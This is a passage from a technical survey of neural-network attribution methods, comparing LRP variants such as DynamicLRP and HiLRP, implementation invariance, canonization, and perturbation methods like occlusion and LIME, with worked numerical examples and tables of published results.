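The guarantee fails if any operation loses relevance, and the losses multiply across operations. If 20 successive operations each pass on 95% of the relevance, only 36% reaches the input. A single normalisation layer without its own rule can reduce the total to almost nothing, as in the previous section.

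Conservation also does not determine which rule to use, even for addition. Suppose c = a + b, with a = 3, b = −1 and a relevance of 2 at c. LRP-0 gives 3 to a and −1 to b. DynamicLRP divides the relevance in proportion to absolute size, which gives 1.5 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 2, as conservation requires. DynamicLRP's rule stays stable when a and b nearly cancel, but it gives a positive score to a term that lowered the sum. HiLRP uses the ordinary gradient for additions, which gives 3 and −1, as LRP-0 does. DynamicLRP and HiLRP therefore give different scores at every skip connection where the terms have opposite signs.

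### How DynamicLRP recovers missing values

DynamicLRP's addition rule needs the values of the terms being added, but PyTorch doesn't keep them in the computation graph after the forward pass. The gradient of a sum with respect to each term is 1 whatever the values are, so PyTorch discards them to save memory. Averaging and concatenation cause the same problem.

DynamicLRP handles this with what Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, which postpones the calculation until the algorithm has found the missing values further back in the graph. Suppose a = −p, where p is the output of a ReLU and equals 3, while b is the output of another ReLU and equals 5. The sum c is 2, and so is its relevance. The algorithm then works as follows:

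1. At the addition, it creates a promise that holds the relevance of 2, and follows the paths to a and b.
2. The path to a first reaches the negation, which stores no values. The algorithm records how to compute a negation and how to pass relevance through one, then moves on.
3. The path next reaches the first ReLU, whose output PyTorch keeps because the gradient depends on it. The algorithm reads the 3 and repeats the negation to get a = −3. The other path leads straight to the second ReLU, so b = 5.
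4. The addition rule now has both values. It gives a 2 × 3/8 = 0.75 and b 1.25. The algorithm passes the 0.75 through the negation and continues from the two ReLUs.

The search always succeeds if the user has turned on gradient tracking for the input, because every path ends at an input or a parameter, and PyTorch has the values of both.

If a path runs through another addition before it reaches a stored value, the algorithm creates a second promise, and the first waits for it. Skip connections can cause a deadlock, in which one branch of the search finds its value and waits for the other branch, which can't continue until the first has passed on its relevance. DynamicLRP breaks the deadlock by letting the second branch look ahead for its value while holding back the relevance until its turn in the usual order of operations.

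Each operation passes on relevance only once, and no two promises repeat the same step, so the extra computation grows at most linearly with the size of the graph. On VGG16, DynamicLRP ran 22 iterations per second, compared with 29 for Zennit, a library with LRP rules for whole layers, and 157 for the plain gradient. On a vision transformer, it ran 9.7 iterations per second, faster than AttnLRP's 6.0. On both networks, it used about 1.6 times as much memory as the other LRP software, which could matter for a large model.

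### What the coverage figure measures

Lee and Millan Arias checked DynamicLRP's coverage on 15 models, including image classifiers, speech recognisers, language models and Mamba, and found that it had a rule for 31,464 of 31,465 nodes. The exception was a weight-normalisation step in the speech model Wav2Vec2. Their counts for the individual models add up to only 30,865, so their figures contain a mistake, but it hardly affects the percentage. None of the models needed its own code. This is a practical advantage over AttnLRP's library, which needs a modified copy of each model.

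However, coverage means only that a rule exists for every node. The ordinary gradient also covers every node in these networks, since PyTorch couldn't train them otherwise, yet gradient times input fails to conserve relevance in transformers and Mamba. *MambaLRP* demonstrates this on Mamba-130M, one of the 15 models. The gradient times input scores summed to a value far from the network's output, while MambaLRP's sums were much closer. Biases accounted for the remaining gap.

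MambaLRP achieves this partly by using different rules for multiplications in the state-space step and those at the gate. DynamicLRP chooses rules by operation type, and both of these are multiplications. Its complete coverage of Mamba is therefore weak evidence that its rules suit Mamba, and Lee and Millan Arias report no faithfulness test on Mamba.

It is also unclear which activation functions the rules cover. The published list of 47 operations includes ReLU, GELU, SiLU and softmax but not sigmoid, tanh or softplus. Mamba uses softplus to compute its step sizes, so the list probably omits some operations that the code can handle. None of the 15 models is an LSTM, which would have tested both sigmoid and tanh.

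### DynamicLRP's faithfulness tests

Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on six models, including five of the 15 in the coverage count. The first four rows below again give the gap between removing the least relevant features first and removing the most relevant first. The other rows give the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token outside the question was in the labelled answer.

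| Model and data | Integrated gradients | Zennit or AttnLRP | DynamicLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 1.39 | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| ViT-B/16, small images | 0.10 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, film reviews | 1.77 | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wikipedia | 1.68 | 3.16 | 2.59 |
| BERT, questions | 0.438 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
| RoBERTa-large, questions | 0.353 | – | 0.937 |
| Flan-T5-large, questions | 0.798 | – | 0.951 |

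DynamicLRP beat integrated gradients in every row. It tied with AttnLRP on the vision transformer, which is unsurprising because it builds on AttnLRP's rules for matrix products and softmax.

AttnLRP did clearly better than DynamicLRP on Llama. Lee and Millan Arias suggest this is because DynamicLRP spreads relevance over more tokens, while rank-based tests favour sharp peaks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the test uses only the order of the tokens, and spreading the scores more evenly without changing that order wouldn't change the result. The two methods must rank some tokens differently, and their different rules for addition are one possible reason.

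The dashes mark models that AttnLRP's library does not support. Achtibat and colleagues had already scored 0.94 with AttnLRP in a similar test on the larger Flan-T5-XL. DynamicLRP's 0.951 is therefore good evidence that a general implementation can reach about the same quality without custom code, but not that DynamicLRP improves on AttnLRP there.

Lee and Millan Arias also checked whether the top token lay in the model's own predicted answer, which is closer to what faithfulness means. On Flan-T5 they report 98.6% for DynamicLRP and 12.7% for integrated gradients. The second figure is hard to believe, because the model's answer matched the label exactly for 84% of the questions. Integrated gradients could hardly score 79.8% on the labelled answers and 12.7% on the predicted ones if both were counted the same way. DynamicLRP also scores higher on the labelled answers, and that comparison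 is safer to rely on.

The other ten models in the coverage count, including GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Whisper, have no faithfulness results. Lee and Millan Arias have shown that DynamicLRP has rules for a wide range of architectures, but they have shown good scores for far fewer.

### HiLRP's four types

Nishankar and colleagues developed HiLRP for hierarchical vision transformers, which reduce the resolution of the image in stages. Swin is one example. PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values before attention, EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with a cheaper linear form, and MaxViT alternates between local and global attention. HiLRP describes all of them with four types of operation:

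| Type | Definition | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | A weighted sum with fixed weights | Convolution, average pooling, query and key projections | Epsilon or gamma |
| Bilinear | A product of two quantities that both depend on the input | Queries times keys, attention weights times values | Split the relevance equally, or hold one factor fixed and give the other everything |
| Normalisation or gating | A value multiplied or divided by a quantity computed from the activations | LayerNorm, softmax, gates | Hold that quantity fixed |
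| Reindexing | Moving values without combining them | Splitting into windows, shifting, concatenation | Move the relevance with the values |

The third type also covers GELU and SiLU, because the factor held fixed, Φ(z) or σ(z), is the ratio of output to input that LRP-0 uses. It covers sigmoid used as a gate, but not as an ordinary activation function, because the ratio σ(z)/z has no finite value at z = 0.

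Patch merging in Swin combines two of these types. It concatenates the vectors of four neighbouring patches, which is a reindexing step, and then multiplies the result by a weight matrix, which is a linear step. Suppose each patch has one value, the four values are 2, 1, 3 and 1, and the weights are 1, −1, 2 and 0. The contributions are 2, −1, 6 and 0, and the merged value is 7. If its relevance is also 7, HiLRP's gamma rule with γ = 0.25 first raises the positive contributions to 2.5 and 7.5. It then splits the relevance in proportion to the adjusted contributions, giving the four patches about 1.94, −0.78, 5.83 and 0, which still add up to 7.

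PVT reduces the grid with a strided convolution, which is a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood, so the same rule applies. Swin's shifted windows only move values, so they need no separate rule.

The bilinear type has two rules, so "one rule for each type" is a slight exaggeration. Classifying an operation as bilinear doesn't settle how to divide its relevance. HiLRP holds the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does. In an ablation by Nishankar and colleagues, this retained 82% of the relevance, compared with 29% for AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax. AttnLRP's treatment located objects better on a plain vision transformer, but the team gave up that advantage to improve conservation. For Mamba's gates, the equal split did better in the tests in *MambaLRP*.

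To apply HiLRP to a new network, the user labels each module with a type. Only three groups of modules need explicit rules (normalisation and GELU, attention, and linear or convolutional layers). All other modules use the ordinary gradient.

This makes it possible to miss a module, much as Captum misses activation functions it doesn't recognise. Some normalisation layers in timm, the library that supplied the pretrained models, bypass a change made to their parent class. The relevance then sums to zero with no error message. HiLRP therefore stops if a normalisation layer runs without its rule.

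The same rules also worked on two models with less common designs. CrossViT has two branches that attend to each other, and HiLRP's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 98% of the test images. CLIP compares images with captions, so Nishankar and colleagues explained the similarity score between an image and a caption instead of a class score. The maps changed with the caption, but CLIP's evidence was diffuse, and the researchers present this result only as an illustration.

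### The conservation test

Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with a naive extension of AttnLRP, which uses AttnLRP's rules where they exist and the raw gradient elsewhere. They divided the sum of the pixel scores by the class score, so that 1 means exact conservation. They also recorded how often the highest-scoring pixel lay within the object, a measure known as the Pointing Game. On 100 images per network, they found:

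| Network | Naive AttnLRP: sum | Naive AttnLRP: pointing | HiLRP: sum | HiLRP: pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

The naive method's scores summed to zero on four networks and to about three times the class score on Swin. Normalisation layers without a rule can cause such zeros. The highest score in these maps still fell on the object at least 80% of the time, because scores that sum to zero can still be highest in the right place. Checking only the location of the highest score would therefore miss the problem. That test is also easy to pass, since most of the objects are large and near the centre of the image.

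Conservation seems to matter only somewhat for finding the object, since maps without it can still do so. HiLRP pointed more accurately on four of the networks, but slightly less accurately on Swin, where the naive sum was furthest from 1. Conservation matters more when someone reads a region's score as a share of the output, because a score of 2 can't mean "2 points of the class score" if the whole map adds up to zero.

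By that standard, HiLRP is better than the naive method but still falls well short. On EfficientViT-B1, 87% of the class score is missing from the map. Nishankar and colleagues describe conservation as exact at the level of tokens and approximate at the level of pixels. In high-precision tests of single operations, the errors were tiny, at most around 10⁻¹¹ for the attention types they checked. Those tests confirm the algebra but give little evidence of how much relevance is preserved through a complete pretrained network.

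They attribute the loss to the gamma rule in the first layers and the convolutions. But the gamma rule conserves total relevance in a layer without biases, as in the patch-merging example. Biases therefore probably absorb a good part of the missing relevance, as they did when Gibaru and Nyiri applied LRP-0 to VGG-16.

### Where the rules run out

Nishankar and colleagues place only one network in the study, MobileViT-v2, outside the four types. They say rules are missing for convolutions that treat each channel separately, gates on whole channels, and a normalisation layer that uses statistics of the entire image. But the convolutions already seem to fit their definition of a linear operation, and the channel gates seem to fit their definition of a gate.

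The normalisation layer is harder. It subtracts an average over the whole image, so every position depends on every other, and relevance that follows this dependence spreads across the map. Nishankar and colleagues tried holding the average fixed, as they do with other statistics, but this made the maps worse at locating objects and didn't improve conservation. HiLRP's pointing score on MobileViT was 0.86, below the 0.95 of naive AttnLRP. This suggests that a rule that works for one member of a type may work badly for another, more than it suggests a gap in the classification.

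Nishankar and colleagues say that the recurrence in state-space models needs a fifth rule, whereas Lee and Millan Arias report that their rules cover every operation in Mamba, which is a state-space model. Both claims can be true because the two groups count different operations. DynamicLRP has rules for the multiplications and additions that make up the recurrence, while HiLRP would treat the whole recurrence as a single mixing operation.

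Even so, HiLRP may not need a new rule. MambaLRP makes the recurrence linear by holding one factor fixed, which is also how HiLRP makes attention linear. Someone would still have to implement this in HiLRP and test the results, which Nishankar and colleagues did not do.

The user also has to choose gamma. HiLRP uses 0.25 in general but 0.05 for the deep convolutional layers of EfficientViT. Nishankar and colleagues first state that conservation holds for every value of gamma, but later report an exception on EfficientViT-B2, where the sum of relevance grew sharply as gamma approached zero and recovered only at the largest value they tried. On Swin and PVT the sum stayed stable at every setting, but on all the networks the location of the highest scores depended on gamma. For DynamicLRP, Lee and Millan Arias used 1.0 for the text classification and language modelling tests and 0.001 for question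 answering. A shared set of rules doesn't remove this tuning, and neither method has a theory for choosing the right value. Nishankar and colleagues suggest choosing gamma layer by layer while conserving relevance, but have not yet done so.

HiLRP's other guarantee depends on the architecture. Nishankar and colleagues prove that if moving the pixels of an image moves the network's internal activations in the same way and leaves the class score unchanged, the relevance map moves with the image. Swin breaks this condition because its windows have fixed positions, so the proof doesn't cover it. Nishankar and colleagues also tested shifting images by whole windows, and HiLRP's maps still had a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the shifted original maps, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map.

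### A finite list of rules

Lee and Millan Arias call DynamicLRP "the first truly model-agnostic LRP solution". The description is fair if it means that one list of rules handles many models without custom code for each, but not if it means that the method would run on any model. The list can go out of date because developers keep writing fused operations, which combine several steps into one to save time. Fast versions of Mamba, for example, run the whole recurrence as a single custom operation. DynamicLRP's published list has no rule for that operation, so the coverage figure for Mamba must come from a version that runs the steps separately.

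Relevance scores, unlike gradients, can also depend on how the graph records an operation. The chain rule gives the same gradient for LayerNorm whether the graph records it as one operation or as a series of means, squares and divisions. DynamicLRP has one rule for LayerNorm as a single operation and other rules for the separate steps, and conservation alone doesn't guarantee that both give the same relevance.

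Sarpong and Commey limit implementation invariance in LRP to the standard rules on specific families of architectures, and You and colleagues found that LRP scores can depend on how a network groups its products. "Model-agnostic" LRP avoids writing new rules for each architecture, but its scores can still depend on the model's implementation.

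## Can two networks that compute the same function get different attributions?

Two networks compute the same function if they give the same output for every input, even if their layers and weights differ. An attribution method has implementation invariance if it always gives such networks identical attributions. Integrated gradients has this property, but DeepLIFT and many versions of LRP do not.

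Sundararajan and colleagues proposed implementation invariance as a requirement for every attribution method. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the input features, without reference to anything in between. They also argue that attributions should not depend on the random starting point of training, which can lead to different weights for the same function when a network has more weights than it needs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that without this requirement, the scores could carry information about the architecture.

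Many methods meet the requirement but can still give different attributions. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients credit the minimum of two positive numbers entirely to the smaller one, as in the earlier example at (3, 1). Another invariant method switches the features on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effects, which gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

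The comparison also has to keep everything except the network the same, including the baseline for integrated gradients. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proposes a variant that follows a causal graph of the features, and proves invariance only for two models that have the same graph.

Shifting the data can change the scores even of an implementation-invariant method. Suppose a network computes 2x, and someone adds 10 to every input and compensates by changing the network to 2(x − 10). For an original input of 3, both versions output 6 and have a gradient of 2. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients give 6 for the original version and 26 for the shifted one. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) lists this as a failure of a separate property, input invariance. Implementation invariance still holds because the two versions are different functions of their inputs.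 If the user also shifts the baseline to 10, the shifted version gets 6 as well, in line with the scaling property that *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes.

### What the chain rule guarantees

Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, because a gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each input. Backpropagation computes the gradient layer by layer, but the chain rule guarantees the same result for any arrangement of layers that computes the function. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad average gradients over several points, so they also give both networks the same attributions.

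DeepLIFT also multiplies slopes along each path, but replaces the slope of each activation function with a ratio of finite changes. This does no harm in a chain with a single number at each step. If x changes h and h changes the output S, then

(ΔS/Δh) · (Δh/Δx) = ΔS/Δx

because Δh cancels. Sundararajan and colleagues present the failure as an inequality between these two sides, but with single numbers they are always equal. The failure requires at least two inputs. When x₁ and x₂ both move away from the baseline, the change in the output results from both, and no single ratio for x₁ exists that the product of slopes would have to match. The intermediate steps then determine how DeepLIFT divides the change.

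### Two equivalent ReLU networks

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two networks:

- Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, the terms ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) are equal. If x₁ is below 1, the outer ReLU returns 0 in both networks. The networks therefore give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), both output 1.

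With a baseline of zeros, the outer ReLU's input in network A rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT therefore uses a slope of 0.5 for both features, giving 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for x₁ and −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 for x₂. Network B subtracts 1 inside the branch for x₁. That branch has an average slope of 2/3 and the outer ReLU has a slope of 1, so x₁ gets 3 × 2/3 = 2 and x₂ gets −1. The attributions sum to 1 in both networks, so checking completeness does not reveal the problem.

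| Method | Network A: x₁, x₂ | Network B: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP without a share for biases | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP-0 | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues label the fourth row simply as LRP. LRP produces their numbers if it divides relevance only among the inputs and ignores the biases. If the biases also receive a share, as in LRP-0, the two networks get the same scores. This is because LRP-0 equals gradient times input in networks whose only activation function is ReLU, so any two such networks that compute the same function get the same scores. Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently may not give them the same scores.

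Guided backpropagation gives networks A and B the same scores, but the score for x₂ is wrong in both. When x₁ is 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0, yet x₂ gets a score of 0 because the signal that reaches its ReLU is negative.

Guided backpropagation can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. For example, a network that outputs its input x unchanged computes the same function as one that outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). At x = −1, the gradient is 1 for both, but guided backpropagation gives 1 for the first network and 0 for the second. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu et al., 2022) lists guided backpropagation among the invariant methods, which this example contradicts.

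### Regrouping a product

In transformers, the order of multiplication can change attributions, just as the position of a bias can. You et al. show this with x₁·x₂·x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A network can compute it as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃), and AttnLRP gives half of a product's relevance to each factor. In the first case, x₃ gets 12, and x₁ and x₂ get 6 each. In the second, x₁ gets 12, and x₂ and x₃ get 6 each.

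| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either grouping | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, either grouping | 8 | 8 | 8 |

All three leave-one-out scores are 24 because setting any input to zero makes the output zero. The integrated gradients also use a baseline of zeros.

CP-LRP avoids this problem by holding the attention weights fixed and giving all the relevance to the values. If the right-hand factor is always the value, x₃ gets the full 24 with either grouping. But writing the same function as x₃·x₂·x₁ would give all 24 to x₁, so the rule depends on the order of the factors instead of their grouping.

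### Tests on linear attention and BERT

You et al. also tested regrouping in a trained network. Linear attention omits the softmax, so it is a product of three matrices that a program can compute as (QKᵀ)V or as Q(KᵀV). The second grouping can be faster because, for 196 tokens with vectors of length 32, KᵀV has only 32 × 32 entries, while QKᵀ has 196 × 196. Someone could therefore change the grouping for speed and unintentionally change the explanations.

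The test used handwritten digits from MNIST, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, with each pixel as a token. The two versions had the same weights, and both classified 85% of the digits correctly. The correlation between their attributions was 1.0 for integrated gradients and 0.79 for AttnLRP. Because the method, weights and function were the same, 0.79 is low, although it would be high for two different methods.

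Integrated gradients passed the invariance test, but its attributions had a correlation of −0.37 with the leave-one-out scores, which measure the effects of removing single pixels. For AttnLRP, the correlation was 0.07 with one grouping and −0.07 with the other.

The minus sign may be partly an artefact, because You and colleagues divided each map by its total before computing the correlation. If a map's total is negative, the division reverses the sign of every score in the map, and so the sign of the correlation.

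They then tested BERT, a 12-layer transformer, on short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). As before, the correlations below are with leave-one-out scores, and the removal gap compares removing the least relevant tokens first with removing the most relevant first, so higher is better.

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
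| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Integrated gradients did worst on both measures. On IMDB, the output fell less when the tokens it ranked highest were removed first than when the tokens it ranked lowest were. The two LRP methods did much better, although LRP in general lacks implementation invariance.

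Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard, however. If two words carry the same information, removing either one alone may change little, so both get low scores. AttnLRP had a slightly larger removal gap than leave-one-out on SST and a gap twice as large on IMDB. The IMDB comparison is less fair to leave-one-out, because the test removed blocks of 16 tokens while the leave-one-out scores came from removing single tokens.

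You et al. attribute CP-LRP's advantage to skipping the softmax. AttnLRP can assign relevance to the equal weights that a softmax produces by default. When the softmax inputs are large but similar, its local slopes poorly predict the effect of removing a token.

You et al. checked this by switching from AttnLRP's treatment to CP-LRP's in only some layers. On SST, switching the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while switching the first six raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the softmax does the most damage in the middle and later layers. But on IMDB, every combination scored between 0.20 and 0.30, and switching the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20. The evidence for their conclusion therefore comes mainly from SST.

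The BERT results provide little evidence about how much implementation invariance matters in standard transformers. BERT has a softmax between the two products, so they can't be regrouped, and You et al. only suggest that a similar failure may occur in BERT.

### Moving relevance to images that cannot matter

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) tests for a more serious failure. The test places four images in a grid and gives each its own classification head, with no connection to the other three images. When a method explains the output of the top-left image's head, any relevance it assigns outside that image is certainly wrong. LRP with the z-plus rule in its convolutional layers passed this test almost perfectly.

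They then insert a linear layer before the classification head. Most of its units pass the head's original inputs through unchanged. Of two extra units, one computes the sum of all the features from the three disconnected images, and the other computes the negative of that sum. Both feed into the head with the same weight, so they cancel and the network's output stays the same for every input.

Suppose the top-left image contributes 2 to a unit in the head and the features of the other images add up to 18. The unit now receives 2, 18 and −18, which still add up to 2. If the unit's relevance is also 2, z-plus drops the −18 and divides the relevance in proportion to 2 and 18. The top-left image gets 0.2, and the other images get a total of 1.8 even though they cannot affect the output.

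The gamma rule with γ = 0.25 reduces the error, but the disconnected images still get about 1.29 of the total relevance of 2. LRP-0 gives them 18 and −18, which cancel at each feature, so the top-left image keeps the full 2. Larger weights on the two extra units would make the z-plus error worse. If those weights were 100 times as large, 99.9% of the relevance would go to the wrong images.

In the maps that Rao and colleagues show for VGG19, most of the relevance moves to the disconnected images. This shows that good results on one network may not carry over to an equivalent one, and that a developer could control which pixels a z-plus map highlights without changing any prediction. It does not show that ordinary training produces such errors, because Rao and colleagues built this network on purpose.

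### Rewriting the network into a standard form

One response is to rewrite equivalent networks into the same form before computing attributions, which researchers call canonization. The main use so far is for batch normalisation. During training, this layer rescales activations by the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of examples. Afterwards it uses stored values, so it only multiplies each activation by a constant and adds another. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes merging it with the nearest convolutional or fully connected layer. If that layer computes w·x + b and batch normalisation turns the result z into s(z − μ) + β, one layer can do both:

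s(w·x + b − μ) + β = (s·w)·x + s(b − μ) + β

The merge can change the scores. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 6 and −4, batch normalisation adds 1 to their sum, and the output of 3 has a relevance of 3. If the layers are separate, z-plus gives 1 to the added constant and 2 to the input that contributed 6. If they are merged, z-plus divides the 3 in proportion to the contributions of 6 and 1, so the same input gets 2.57. LRP-0 gives the inputs 6 and −4 either way. Merging makes the z-plus scores consistent, but 2.57 is not necessarily more accurate than 2.

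Other arrangements of batch normalisation and convolution are harder to merge. When batch normalisation comes before a convolution that pads the image with zeros, the merged bias has to differ near the edges, but a standard convolution uses the same bias everywhere. In DenseNet, a ReLU between the two layers prevents merging them directly. Pahde and colleagues deal with this by rewriting, for example, ReLU(x − 2) as max(x, 2) − 2 and merging the subtraction into the next convolution. But max(x, 2) outputs 2 when x is 0, so with this new activation function, LRP's ratio f(z)/z grows without bound as z approaches zero.

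Pahde and colleagues compared attributions before and after canonization on images from 50 ImageNet classes. They blurred regions in order of relevance and measured the average fall in the class score, so higher is better:

| Network | Excitation backpropagation | LRP, alpha-beta | LRP, epsilon-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
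| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 |

Canonization helped in eight of the twelve cases and hurt in one. DenseNet improved most, despite its awkward activation function. But the maps for different classes often became more alike, which Pahde and colleagues put down to a tighter focus on the main object. Canonization is therefore usually worth trying on such networks, but these gains don't show that it restores implementation invariance.

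Full invariance would require a standard form for every pair of equivalent networks. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists several ways to change a ReLU network without changing its function:

- reorder the units in a layer
- multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number
- add a unit whose outgoing weights are zero
- duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies

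None of these would affect LRP-0, z-plus or the gamma rule, because the contributions each rule compares either stay the same or split into equal parts that add up to the original.

The harmful changes involve cancellation or moved constants. Merging consecutive linear layers would undo the construction by Rao and colleagues by removing its two extra units. But if someone instead added two identical ReLU units with outgoing weights of 1 and −1, merging linear layers would not remove them. The canonizer would have to detect units that cancel, and the cancellation could be spread over many units. Networks A and B are harder still, because the canonizer would have to detect that the outer ReLU removes their differences when x₁ is below 1.

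For x₁·x₂·x₃, it would be enough to treat the product as one operation and split the relevance equally among the three inputs. Each would get 8, as with integrated gradients. You et al. suggest a similar approach for whole attention blocks but do not develop it. The simple version doesn't work there because of softmax, and layer normalisation can't be merged the way batch normalisation can, because its statistics depend on the current input. Pahde et al. left vision transformers to future work.

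### Should an explanation depend on the internal computation?

Another response is that some dependence on the implementation is appropriate. Pahde and colleagues point out that propagation methods explain a prediction by following messages through the network, so the network's structure affects the explanation by design. Gibaru and Nyiri define relevance as a flow through the active parts of the computation graph. On this view, two networks with different graphs can have different relevance scores without either set being wrong.

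Networks with the same behaviour can work differently inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two systems of four noisy on-off units. In one, each unit computes a parity function of the other three. In the other, the units form a chain, and each later unit copies the one before it. In both, the output matches the input about 58% of the time after two steps, whatever the starting state. But the parity network scores 0.28 bits on a measure of how far its units work as an integrated whole, while the chain scores 0. Detecting this difference requires a method that examines the network's internals.

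This argument does not justify the z-plus map. Rao and colleagues' altered network does process the disconnected images, but it adds and subtracts the same amount. An accurate account of the internal computation would include both the 18 and the −18, as LRP-0 does before they cancel. Z-plus keeps only the 18, so its map misdescribes both the mechanism and the function.

Anyone who argues that attributions should depend on a network's computation also has to say which parts of the computation matter. A complete record of the computation is always available, but *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that it is usually too long to be a good explanation. More abstract descriptions aren't unique. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), every neural network implements every algorithm, under minimal conditions,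 if the algorithm may be mapped onto the network in any way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares families of circuits instead of single ones because one circuit can have several interpretations and one interpretation can fit several circuits.

*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) proposes a compromise called slice invariance. A unit's score may depend on what the unit computes and how the output depends on it, but not on where the user cuts the network to examine it. The paper adds a rule that a unit that behaves exactly like an input must get that input's score, and proves that only one measure, based on derivatives, satisfies both requirements. For x₁·x₂·x₃, such a measure could score the intermediate product x₁x₂, which exists only in the grouping (x₁x₂)x₃, while x₁, x₂ and x₃ would keep the same scores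 in both groupings.

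## How do methods that only change the input work?

Occlusion, LIME, RISE and Shapley values all explain a model by running it on altered copies of the input and comparing the outputs. Their formulas contain the function f that turns an input into an output, but no layers or activation functions, so two networks that compute the same function get the same scores if the altered copies are the same. All four methods also work on random forests and on models behind a web interface.

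The methods differ in which parts of the input they remove together and in how they turn the outputs into scores. These differences alone are enough to make them give different scores for very simple functions.

### Removing one part at a time

Occlusion replaces each patch of an image with a baseline value, such as grey, and scores the patch by how much the output falls. If patches overlap, a pixel usually gets the average score of the patches that cover it. Leave-one-out is the same calculation for a single feature, such as one word of a sentence.

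Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top prediction changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. Looking only at the feature map would therefore have misidentified the part of the image that most affected the classification.

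A 224 × 224 image contains 256 non-overlapping patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so occluding them one at a time takes 256 extra forward passes. Occluding one pixel at a time would take 50,176.

### Removing many parts at random

Occlusion can't show what happens when several parts are missing at once. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, removes random combinations:

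1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. For text, use words.
2. Make random copies of the image, replace some superpixels in each with grey, and run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output from the superpixels that are present. Its coefficients are the scores.

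To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues limited the formula to a few features, such as 10 superpixels. They used LIME to explain predictions from random forests, the Inception image classifier and a support vector machine. The support vector machine distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

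LIME's linear formula can fit badly if the model is highly nonlinear even near the input. The choice of features also limits what LIME can find. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the presence or absence of superpixels can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro". The random copies add noise too. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this noise because of the weights, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking it. Running LIME twice with different random copies is an easy way to check for it.

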